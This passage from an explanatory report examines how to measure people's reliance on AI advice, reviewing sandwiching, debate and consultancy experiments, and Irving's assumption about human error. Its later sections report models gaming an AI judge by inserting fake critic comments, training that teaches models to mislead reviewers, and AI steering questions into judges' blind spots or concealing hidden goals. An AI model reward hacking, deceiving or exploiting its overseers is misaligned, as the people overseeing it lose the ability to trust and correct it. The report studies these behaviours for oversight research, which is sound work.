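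Nobody knows which key is closer to the truth. The panelists agreed poorly with one another and gave more severe grades overall than those in the database, so they may have had a lower threshold for disease. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude only that the results changed between the two expert keys, not that the panel corrected the database.

A team should choose its keys before it calculates any reliance scores, or it may be tempted to keep the ones that give the result it hoped for. Reasonable choices include the majority's answers, the unanimous answers only, and two keys that settle the undecided cases, one in the AI's favour and one against it. Each score needs its own confidence interval, because the range of scores across keys does not measure sampling uncertainty. Recruiting more students would narrow the interval in each row of the table, but bringing the scores closer together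 would take better evidence about the 23 doubtful knees, such as later scans of the same patients.

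## What scalable oversight experiments show about reliance

An expert panel can supply an answer key only while some experts know more than the AI. Researchers in scalable oversight are preparing for a time when none do, but they run their experiments on questions that experts can still answer. The usual set-up, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is called sandwiching because the AI knows more than the non-experts who supervise it but less than the experts who check the result.

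Suppose people with no medical training use an AI to answer questions about surgery, and surgeons have supplied the answer key. The participants can't consult the surgeons, so they are in the position surgeons would be in if AI knew more than any of them. The experimenters can still grade the answers. If a way of supervising the AI fails in this experiment, there is little reason to trust it when there is no answer key.

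Sandwiching tests reliance because the AI is right more often than the participant, so the participant should usually follow it, but can do better than the AI only by overruling it where it is wrong. Oversight researchers mostly report overall accuracy instead of RAIR and RSR, but some recorded people's answers before and after the AI's advice, which is enough to calculate similar figures.

### Did people catch errors or just answer what they knew?

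Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early sandwiching experiment in 2022. People talked with a language model about multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, MMLU (factual knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The benchmarks supplied the answer key, and the model's errors were natural rather than planted. People using the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

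Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a pattern that doesn't fit this explanation well. On MMLU, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a replication, the gap was wider (3.6 against 5.8). If questioning the model exposed its errors, longer conversations should have helped. They suggest that people may have followed a simpler strategy, answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't.

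The message counts don't prove this. Hard questions probably cause both longer conversations and more mistakes, so cross-examination could have helped even though longer conversations had lower accuracy. The pattern also didn't appear on QuALITY, where people with the model again did better than the model alone.

Still, the simpler strategy could produce a result like Bowman and colleagues' without anyone finding a flaw in the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can only guess at the rest. The model correctly answers 21 of those 30 and 49 of the other 70, for a score of 70. If the person answers the 30 and copies the model on the rest, they score 79. Now suppose a newer model correctly answers all 30 and 60 of the other 70. The same strategy scores 90, but so does the model alone. The person beat the first model only because it missed 9 of the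 questions they could answer, and the newer model gets those right.

### Two experiments in which people did no better than the AI

Recchia and colleagues chose obscure subjects for their own experiments: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. This reduced the influence of what people already knew. Experts checked the answer key, and the AI's mistakes were natural.

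In the first experiment, 192 people each received four questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, they gave an answer with a probability, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The instructions said that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and suggested some of the questioning techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when asked directly beforehand.

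People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but remained below the AI's 75%. On average, the odds they gave to the AI's answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong, so they responded to the quality of the advice but still moved towards the wrong answers.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the AI's direct answer had been wrong. People got 72 of these right (38%), compared with about 82% of the other questions. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the AI had argued for the right answer this time, so those people had followed the AI rather than overruled it. In 40 others, people caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. By this count, people overcame the AI's error in about a fifth of the 192 cases.

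Half the participants also saw the AI's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference too small to count as an overall benefit. When the AI's direct answer was wrong, participants who had seen the arguments were clearly more accurate than those who hadn't, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 questions. For each one, they gave a first probability, read a fixed answer written by GPT-4, gave another probability, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and then gave a final one. Using fixed answers, which were again right 75% of the time, avoided the problem of the AI changing its answer during the conversation. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things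 to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%. More worryingly, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues offered the second group of recruits a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this didn't prevent the effect. They attribute it to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what they already believe. For example, an answer about a Lojban sentence might define nine words correctly but still give the wrong translation. Someone who looks up the nine words will find that every definition is right and may take that as evidence that the translation is too.

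Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also scored 73%. If their mistakes had been independent of GPT-4's, the person or GPT-4, or both, would have been right on about 93% of the questions. A supervisor who could tell which one to believe would then have gained a lot, but people with both GPT-4's answer and the web did no better than people with the web alone. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Recchia and colleagues did not randomly assign people to this small group, so its average is a rough guide at best.

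### Why a method has to beat simple agreement

In both experiments, people would have scored 75% by agreeing with the AI every time. This deference baseline matters more in oversight than in most uses of AI advice. A doctor who always agrees with an accurate AI may still treat patients well, but a supervisor who always agrees with it provides no check on it. If developers train a model on that supervisor's approvals, the training only reinforces the answers the model already gives, and it would do the same if the model had learned to mislead people.

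Without the baseline, researchers may also mistake a better model for better supervision. Someone who agrees with everything scores 75% with the AI in these experiments and would score 95% with an AI that is right 95% of the time. As models improved, a chart of accuracy would appear to show progress in oversight even if nobody had caught an error.

Overall accuracy can also hide useful supervision. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that when judgements serve as rewards in training, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, the people who saw arguments for both answers finished two points below the baseline, but they caught some of the AI's errors, whereas someone who always agrees with the AI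 catches none. Depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does, they could be the better supervisors. A study of oversight should therefore report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, along with the comparison to the baseline.

### Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did beat the baseline in *Human-AI Complementarity* by asking people about only some of the cases. The Google DeepMind team took 1,918 sentences that the company's chatbot had written for users and asked whether each was factually accurate. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged every sentence, and their majority answer served as the answer key.

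A second AI, built to check facts, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict on each sentence. Its mistakes arose naturally. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining answers that agreed with this verdict. People recruited online judged the same sentences without help.

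The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several of them was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority's answer on those sentences and the AI's on the other 1,638 brought overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

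This method takes part of the reliance decision away from the person. A rule set in advance determines whose answer counts, so nobody has to notice that the AI is wrong on a particular sentence. The method works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, because nobody sees the sentences the AI is confident about, including those it gets wrong.

Jain and colleagues then tested whether showing people the AI's output could help them with the sentences the AI was unsure about. They ran ten versions of the task, one without help and nine that showed different parts of the output. The table includes three of them. The 45% is approximate because it was calculated from the other figures in the row.

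| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong. In a group of sentences that all had low AI confidence scores, people reached the same answer as the AI on roughly 58% without help and about 74% with the verdicts. Agreeing more often would have improved their accuracy on the full set of sentences, but the AI was barely better than chance on this group. Showing people the low confidence scores didn't prevent over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also did significantly worse than unaided people.

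People can simply accept a verdict, but they have to draw their own conclusion from quotes. Quotes can also help when the AI finds the right passage but misunderstands it and reaches the wrong verdict, because a person who sees only the passage can still get the answer right. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. It also can't provide an RSR, because nobody gave a first answer.

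To get enough answers for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the version with search results and quotes. Combining those votes with the AI's answers on the other sentences raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. But they opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so some participants had already practised. In a later round, combining practised participants' answers with the AI's in the same way gave 90.3% accuracy when participants had no help and 90.5% when they had search results and quotes. Practice could account for about half of the earlier gain, though the comparison is rough because the later round had fewer answers per sentence.

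In that later round, the search results and quotes no longer helped significantly, and the full display of reasoning, verdicts and confidence reduced accuracy. On the 280 sentences, individual accuracy without help had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, while with the full display it was 70.0%. The AI hadn't changed, but its advice was now less useful. If people's errors are independent of the AI's, the AI is right in about 43% of its disagreements with someone who is right 67.3% of the time, but in only about 35% of those with someone who is right 74.1% of the time. A person who gives the AI's verdict the same weight as before will therefore lose more right answers than before.

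Jain and colleagues drew their later recruits from the same pool but didn't follow the same individuals throughout. Better raters may simply have been more likely to return. In either case, the best way to display AI advice depends on its users' skill, so a study of novices in their first hour is weak evidence about people who do the job every day.

### Debate and consultancy

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as another way to supervise a more knowledgeable AI. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides between them. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. A judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument alone may then recognise it once the other debater points it out.

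Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer. In the standard version, the experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant will score 50%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and consultancy on scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as 3D-printed organs and mirror molecules. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, using sources such as NASA for the true ones. No outside expert checked the statements. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for whichever statement the team assigned to it. The study included 507 people in five experiments, but the main comparison is between 92 people who read a debate and 80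 who talked with a consultant. Everyone judged one pair of statements, before and after the debate or consultation.

Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and fell with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The table breaks these figures down by what happened to people's first answers.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 of 92 | 41 of 80 |
| Right at the end | 53 of 92 | 39 of 80 |
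| Wrong first answers that people corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right first answers that people gave up | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate did better than consultancy because people rarely gave up right answers, not because it corrected more wrong ones. Part of the reason is that someone with the right answer whose consultant argues for the wrong one hears only the case against their answer, while a debate always includes the case for it. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, even though they became no more accurate.

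The starting accuracy of 41.3% partly reflects how Carro and colleagues selected their sample. They first asked people about the general topic, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist. They aimed for about half of each group to hold a false general belief, and dropped some responses at random where necessary. People with a false belief usually chose the false statement as well. In the debate group, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while accuracy among people with a true belief rose from 62% to 70%. If 80% of the group had held true beliefs, the same changes would have raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16.

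The design balanced only the general beliefs, so the two groups could differ on the specific statements. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which gave its members more wrong answers to correct. If the 23 people who changed their answers had been a random quarter of the group, accuracy would have risen by about four points. The other 12 points of the gain are harder to explain without debate. The difference in the groups' final accuracy, 57.6% against 48.8%, is not significant by itself.

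Copying an AI's answers would have worked much better than judging a debate. When Carro and colleagues asked five less capable models to choose between the statements, with no debate and no instructions about what to believe, the models were right between 85% and 93% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help people who face AI systems that argue for falsehoods as readily as for truths, but not that debate beats deferring to an AI that answers honestly.

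Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, on a subject people already had strong opinions about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The answer key came from an existing dataset in which experts had checked the claims against journal articles. GPT-4o argued for assigned sides, and the judges could question it between rounds.

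Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's advantage was 15 points for people with mainstream views but only 5 points, which was not significant, for sceptics. As in Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate helped mainly by preventing people from giving up right answers. At low, moderate and high levels of initial confidence, people gave up significantly fewer right answers in debate than in consultancy, while the rates at which they corrected wrong answers didn't differ significantly.

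Rahman and colleagues also report how people responded when the consultant disagreed with their first answer. When the person was wrong and the consultant right, the person switched in 74.7% of 83 cases. When the person was right and the consultant wrong, the person kept their answer in 49.3% of 140 cases. These rates are in effect a RAIR of 0.75 and an RSR of 0.49. They add up to 1.24, so people could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent. Consultancy still made them slightly less accurate, because the consultant opposed people who were right more often than people who were wrong. This imbalance arose because people started out right about 60% of the time and the consultant's side was assigned at random.

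### Natural errors and assigned sides

A study's conclusion can depend on whether the AI makes its own mistakes or argues for an assigned side, even if people behave the same way in both cases. Suppose a person is right on 60 of 100 two-answer questions and has a RAIR of 0.75 and an RSR of 0.5, close to the figures for Rahman and colleagues' judges. The person keeps any answer that the AI agrees with, and their errors are independent of the AI's.

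| How often the AI is right | Wrong answers the person corrects | Right answers the person gives up | Person's final score | Score from always agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (assigned sides) | 15 of 20 | 15 of 30 | 60 | 50 |
| 75% | 22.5 of 30 | 7.5 of 15 | 75 | 75 |
| 90% | 27 of 36 | 3 of 6 | 84 | 90 |

With assigned sides, the AI seems useless to this person, who still beats the deference baseline by ten points. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the person gains 24 points from the advice but finishes six points below the baseline. A reader who saw only the first row might conclude that the person should listen to the AI less, while one who saw only the last row might conclude that the person should listen more.

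Real people wouldn't keep the same RAIR and RSR in all three rows. Assigned sides, like frequent planted errors, will probably make them warier, so their RSR may be higher than it would be with an AI they have learned to trust.

Sincere mistakes also differ from falsehoods an AI is assigned to defend. A sincerely mistaken AI may be consistent however often someone questions it, and whatever misled it may mislead the person too. An AI defending an assigned falsehood may have the right answer available and argue against it. Because developers train their models to be truthful, it may also argue half-heartedly or drift towards the truth. Carro and colleagues worried about such drift and required their debaters to stick to a consistent line. Assigning sides therefore simulates deliberate deception better than it simulates honest mistakes. The simulation is still imperfect, because the assignment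 determines when the AI argues for a falsehood, whereas a deceptive AI could lie only on the questions its supervisor is least able to judge.

Elasky and colleagues argue that assigning sides also makes consultancy an artificially weak baseline, because the consultant may have to defend an answer it wouldn't have given. They instead compared open consultancy, in which the AI argues for its own answer, with a form of debate in which a second AI may agree or disagree with the first. The judges were weaker AI models rather than people, and the tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles with answers that a computer could check. Adding the second AI significantly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the second AI was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking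 them.

The evidence from people is less encouraging when the AI's errors are natural. The two-sided arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment were similar to a one-round debate and produced no significant gain in overall accuracy. Jain and colleagues also showed people two AI fact-checks with opposite verdicts. These people were right 64.9% of the time, slightly but not significantly less often than people without help. They didn't over-rely on the AI when its preferred verdict was wrong, but they gained nothing when that verdict was right. Neither test was a full debate. Jain and colleagues hadn't trained their AI to argue for both sides, and the two fact-checks were so long that people may have ignored them.

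A team can measure both overall performance and resistance to wrong advice by letting the AI give its own answers on a random sample of questions and assigning it sides on others. The random sample shows how people compare with the deference baseline at a realistic error rate, and the assigned sides provide enough wrong advice to estimate RSR. In the table's example, an AI that is right 90% of the time disagrees with a correct first answer in six of 100 decisions, so collecting 60 such cases would take 1,000 decisions. With assigned sides, it would take 200. The team should report the results separately and, if possible, use different participants for each part, so that wariness from one doesn't carry over to the other.

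## Whether the results carry over to questions nobody can check

Planted errors, delayed resolution and sandwiching all measure how people handle items that someone can eventually score. To apply the results to items that nobody can score, a team has to assume that people treat both kinds of item alike, and that the AI's errors on both are similar in kind, frequency and how hard they are to detect. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the errors planted in AI-written literature reviews. That figure is a poor guide to AI-written research proposals if reviewers only skim the proposals, or if the usual mistake in a proposal is a badly chosen question rather than a wrong number.

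A team can test parts of this inference without an answer key.

| What has to match | What the team can compare | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| How people treat the items | Time spent, sources opened and how often people switch to the AI's answer | Whether the same effort works as well on the real items |
| Kinds of error | Errors that experts find in a sample of real items | Kinds that the experts don't recognise as errors |
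| Frequency of errors | How often the AI contradicts itself when it answers the same item several times | Mistakes that it repeats every time |
| Difficulty of detection | How often a second reviewer finds errors that the first one missed | Errors that both reviewers miss |

A difference in difficulty alone can change a result considerably. In Dong and colleagues' study of teaching videos, the experts' hit rate was 44% overall, but it was 29% for planted scores that were two points off, 41% for three points and 55% for four. Suppose 80% of the AI's natural errors were two points off, 15% three and 5% four. If the rate for each size carried over, the same experts would catch only about 32% of the natural errors. To make this correction, the team has to know how large the natural errors are, which requires an answer key for at least a sample of them.

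Researchers who try to get truthful answers from language models on tasks beyond human ability have a similar problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual test datasets are too easy in three respects: no feature stands out more than whether a statement is true, right and wrong examples are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. When Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lacked these features, no method did reliably well. They tested models, not people, but a reliance study could go wrong in the same ways. Real research reports may be fluent enough to distract from a mistake, most of their claims may be right, and some of the questions may have no settled answer.

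### Irving's assumption about human error

Scalable oversight also has to allow for mistakes that all the human judges share. Geoffrey Irving, who helped to propose debate and later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), looked for an assumption about human judges that is weaker than trusting them on everything. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that they are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones:

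$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}(\text{judges are wrong about } x) \le \varepsilon$$

Here μ is the distribution of questions, meaning how often each question comes up.

Irving then changes the rules of debate to allow for these errors. One AI, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and her case rests on smaller questions that people answer. A second AI, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may replace people's answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of μ. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only when her case holds up under every replacement Bob is allowed to make. If people's mistakes make up less than ε of μ, Bob could have corrected all of them, so Alice can't have won because of a human mistake.

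Irving wants assumptions that experiments can verify. In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and decision theory, objected that for many of the questions there are no true answers to compare people's answers with, and asked how anyone could then decide what ε should be.

Dai also argued that the rule may be too strict to be useful. If μ covers a million equally common questions and ε is 1%, Bob can replace 10,000 answers. If only 200 of those questions are relevant to Alice's claim, Bob can replace the answers to all 200, and Alice loses even when she is right. Dai was unsure how far this applies, since it depends on Bob choosing which answers to replace after seeing what the debate is about. Irving's more detailed version of the rules does seem to allow that.

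Irving answered the question about ε in two ways. In some cases, people can get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as a team of specialists with more time, and use those answers to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until it starts to interfere with a task such as AI safety research, then lower it a little.

### Testing Irving's two replies

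A team can estimate ε by checking a sample more carefully, as long as the extra effort reveals the mistakes. Suppose the team draws 500 questions from μ, has specialists answer them again at length and finds that the ordinary judges got 10 wrong. The estimate of ε is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.6%. Confirming that ε is very small takes a larger sample. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%, the specialists would have to recheck about 3,000 questions and find no mistakes.

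But the specialists can't find mistakes that they would also make. If they share half of the ordinary judges' errors, the true rate in the example is 4%, and a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The team can look for signs of missed mistakes by increasing the specialists' effort in steps. If the specialists find 10 mistakes after a day of work per question and 18 in the same sample after a week, there are probably more to find. If they find only the same 10 after a week, either there are no others or the extra work doesn't reveal them, and the team can't tell which.

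Irving's second reply is to raise ε as far as the work allows instead of estimating it. A higher ε makes the debate stricter because Bob can replace more answers. Irving acknowledges that this sets ε by what is competitive and not by what is safe, and that the option "isn't amazing". If people are wrong on 5% of questions and the work stalls at 3%, developers will settle somewhat below 3% and have no guarantee against the remaining mistakes.

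The procedure also requires developers to recognise progress, which is hard without true answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted part of a set of human preferences, then used the set to train a model that scores answers. When half the preferences were corrupted, picking the highest-scoring answers worked no better than picking at random. The scores still kept rising, so a team that watched only the scores would have missed the problem.

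The two replies are more useful together. If specialists find that ordinary judges are wrong on at least 4% of questions, and the work stalls once ε passes 3%, the team learns that it can't have both the guarantee and the progress. It would have to find better judges or restrict the AI to questions that people do better on.

### Ordinary questions and steered questions

An error rate also depends on which questions people face. Suppose judges are wrong about a particular 2% of ordinary questions and right about the rest. Out of 1,000 ordinary questions, they get 20 wrong. Now suppose an AI system has learned in training to steer 40% of its questions into that 2%. The judges get 400 of its 1,000 questions wrong, although their judgement hasn't changed. An experiment with ordinary questions would have correctly measured the 2% error rate, but it wouldn't have shown that the rate would be 40%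 with this system.

Irving calls the two kinds of distribution natural and induced. The natural one might be the questions people normally receive, and the induced one consists of the questions that trained debaters end up asking them. Irving's assumption could hold for the natural distribution and fail badly for the induced one.

Researchers can always observe the induced distribution by running the trained system and recording its questions, but they may not know the natural distribution. A team should therefore draw its sample for rechecking from the questions the system actually asks. In the example, a sample of 500 such questions would contain about 200 mistakes instead of 10. The estimate would hold only for that version of the system, because further training could change which questions it asks. Steered questions may also be so strange that even specialists can't answer them reliably.

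The same thing can happen when the question is always "Is this solution right?" and training changes the solutions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition mathematics and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. They used an answer key only to measure accuracy. The model's accuracy rose to a peak of about 73% and then fell while its reward kept rising, so without the key nobody could have told when to stop training. The model had learned to add comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

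Adding an AI critic, which turned the training into a debate, kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy to about 75%, compared with 77% for training on the true answers. But the critic also learned to fool the judge, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of its criticisms to keep it from winning almost every time. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

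The judge in that experiment was an AI, and the evidence about human judges is weaker. The best-known study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), reports that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people but did not make them correct more often. It also measured how often people accepted answers that were wrong both before and after training, which is a form of over-reliance.

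A later review of the code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training. The models had to answer questions about stories, but the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the answer. The model that supplied the reward wasn't given the stories. With these faults, the models could learn almost nothing except how to sound plausible. When the reviewers fixed the faults and used a newer model in one of the three set-ups, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they didn't repeat the tests with people, so the size of the effect on human judges remains unknown.

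### Errors that survive review

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this concern to research that AI agents do on the safety of their successors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues imagine that such research leads to an overall estimate of how likely the next system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it, because the research includes many tasks without clear success criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

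One such task is deciding what an indirect test implies. Researchers can't release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they test its honesty in artificial settings and then judge how much the results matter. Another is combining evidence that rests on shared assumptions. Suppose each of ten papers has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on a theory that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all be wrong if it were, that chance is at least 5%. A reviewer could check each paper carefully and still not notice that they all depend on the same theory.

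According to this argument, training on reviewers' approval concentrates the remaining mistakes where review is weakest. In a simple model of how this could happen, an AI makes 50 errors that are easy to spot and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Each round of training removes exactly the errors that reviewers caught.

| Rounds of training | Easy errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Share caught | Missed | Missed, according to a team that still assumes 50% are caught |
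|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 16 | 32% | 34 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 8 | 24% | 26 | 8 |

The AI gets better in every round, but the reviewers' hit rate falls by half even though they are as skilled as before. A team that measured the hit rate before training would now estimate that 8 errors remain when there are 26. Real training could turn out worse than this model, since it might also teach the AI new errors that reviewers tend to miss.

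Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, and a reviewer may not look for it. Planting errors that imitate human mistakes would not test whether reviewers catch errors of this kind. One of the paper's proposals comes closer to testing this. An AI hides errors in a collection of research papers, a second team with AI help tries to find them, and the researchers record which kinds the team misses.

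Pfau, a coauthor, adds in an online comment that the work requires judgement throughout. An agent that writes code for an experiment makes dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. A study that scores people on each claim in a report would miss any decision that doesn't appear as a claim. Pfau also points out that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and that mistakes differ less when copies of one model do most of the research.

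Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), because much of this work consists of experiments and looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science tends to correct its errors over time. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until later experiments and theory forced them to give up the idea. The disagreement is largely about whether later experiments will expose a mistake before anyone acts on it. Physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without much harm, but developers who wrongly judge a powerful system safe may release it.

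### Whether there is a right answer at all

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on systematic human error, makes the working assumption that the AI's outputs have "in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can see that quality immediately. This lets AISI treat human error as a design problem and ask whether training improves if developers give more weight to confident judges, pool several people's judgements, let judges talk to each other or give them more time.

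Bowkis and colleagues, who also worked at AISI, doubt that human approval is a good guide to the truth and that the agenda's methods will be enough. They don't deny that there is a truth about, for example, whether a system is pursuing hidden goals. Irving's ε also depends on the agenda's assumption that the questions have right answers, because otherwise people couldn't be wrong on 2% of them.

For some outputs the assumption is doubtful. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes experts who rated an AI's replies about mental health. Their ratings of how well the replies handled boundaries had an intraclass correlation of 0.087, which means, roughly, that differences between the replies accounted for only 9% of the variation in the ratings. The experts disagreed most on suicide and self-harm. They seem to have applied different standards, so an average of their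 ratings may represent nobody's view. When experts' standards differ, a team can't meaningfully measure how often users relied on the AI appropriately until it has chosen one standard or a separate answer key for each school of thought.

### Partial tests of the inference

If a question has a right answer that nobody can obtain yet, a team can practise predicting reliance on such questions by using ones it can check. It sorts the checkable questions by difficulty, measures reliance on the easier ones, writes down a prediction for the hardest, and then scores the hardest to test the prediction. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of hard questions with known answers: tasks like those used in sandwiching, and finished research too recent for the AI to have learned.

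Suppose people's relative self-reliance (RSR) is 80% on questions that take a specialist ten minutes, 72% on those that take an hour and 64% on those that take a day. Extending this trend in a straight line gives 56% for questions that take a week. If the measured result is 35%, the extrapolation has failed on questions the team can still check, and the team should not extend it to harder ones. If the result is 55%, the extrapolation has held for one step beyond the original data.

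The test needs a lot of data. With 100 relevant cases at each level, the gap between prediction and result has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so researchers would not detect a fall to 45%. A straight line may also be the wrong shape. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Engels, Baek and colleagues, models an AI's skill at oversight games as a line with a flat stretch at each end, so a trend in the middle can stop abruptly. Apart from difficulty, a question that takes a week to check differs from one that nobody can check because it has a procedure that settles it. People may use parts of that procedure when they decide whether to follow the AI.

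Another test is to score the same items by two proxies. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) did something like this with AI judges that looked for factual errors in answers based on source documents. The researchers had induced particular false claims, and at first they counted any objection to an answer without those claims as a false alarm. People then reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms. The judge had found a different, real error in 22 of them, the label was wrong in two, and one was unclear. In a reliance study, the first scoring method would have recorded correct objections as under-reliance.

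Two proxies can also disagree about which of two interfaces is better. If people catch more planted errors with the first interface but make better decisions with the second according to an expert panel, at least one proxy is misleading about the real task. Agreement is weaker evidence that the proxies are right, because the panel and the people who planted the errors may have overlooked the same kinds of mistake. For tasks without clear criteria, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest substituting the verdicts of a more powerful AI judge, kept out of the training, for the truth. This would be an inexpensive second proxy, but it may miss the same mistakes as the judge used in training, especially if one company trained both.

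The most direct test is to apply delayed resolution to the real items, recording every decision and scoring it if someone later settles the question. This doesn't assume that the proxy items resemble the real ones. If people missed 30% of the planted errors but 60% of the AI's mistakes on the settled items, the proxy underestimated the miss rate for those items by 30 percentage points.

But the decisions that get settled are probably the easier ones. Suppose the team stores 200 decisions, and 60 are settled within two years, of which 12 turn out to be mistaken. The error rate is 20% among the settled decisions, but it could be anywhere from 6% to 76% among all 200, depending on the other 140. Comparing decisions settled early with those settled late gives a hint about the rest. If 10% of the decisions settled in the first year were mistaken and 30% of those settled in the second, the rate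 among the unsettled ones may well be higher still.

Some questions can't safely be answered by waiting to see what happens. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct test of whether it works, but it may kill them, while a test in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in the body. A company can try out an AI's business advice and look at its profits. But releasing a very powerful AI system to find out whether reviewers were right to approve it would be irresponsible, so the team has only indirect tests for that decision.

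## A complete study worked through with numbers

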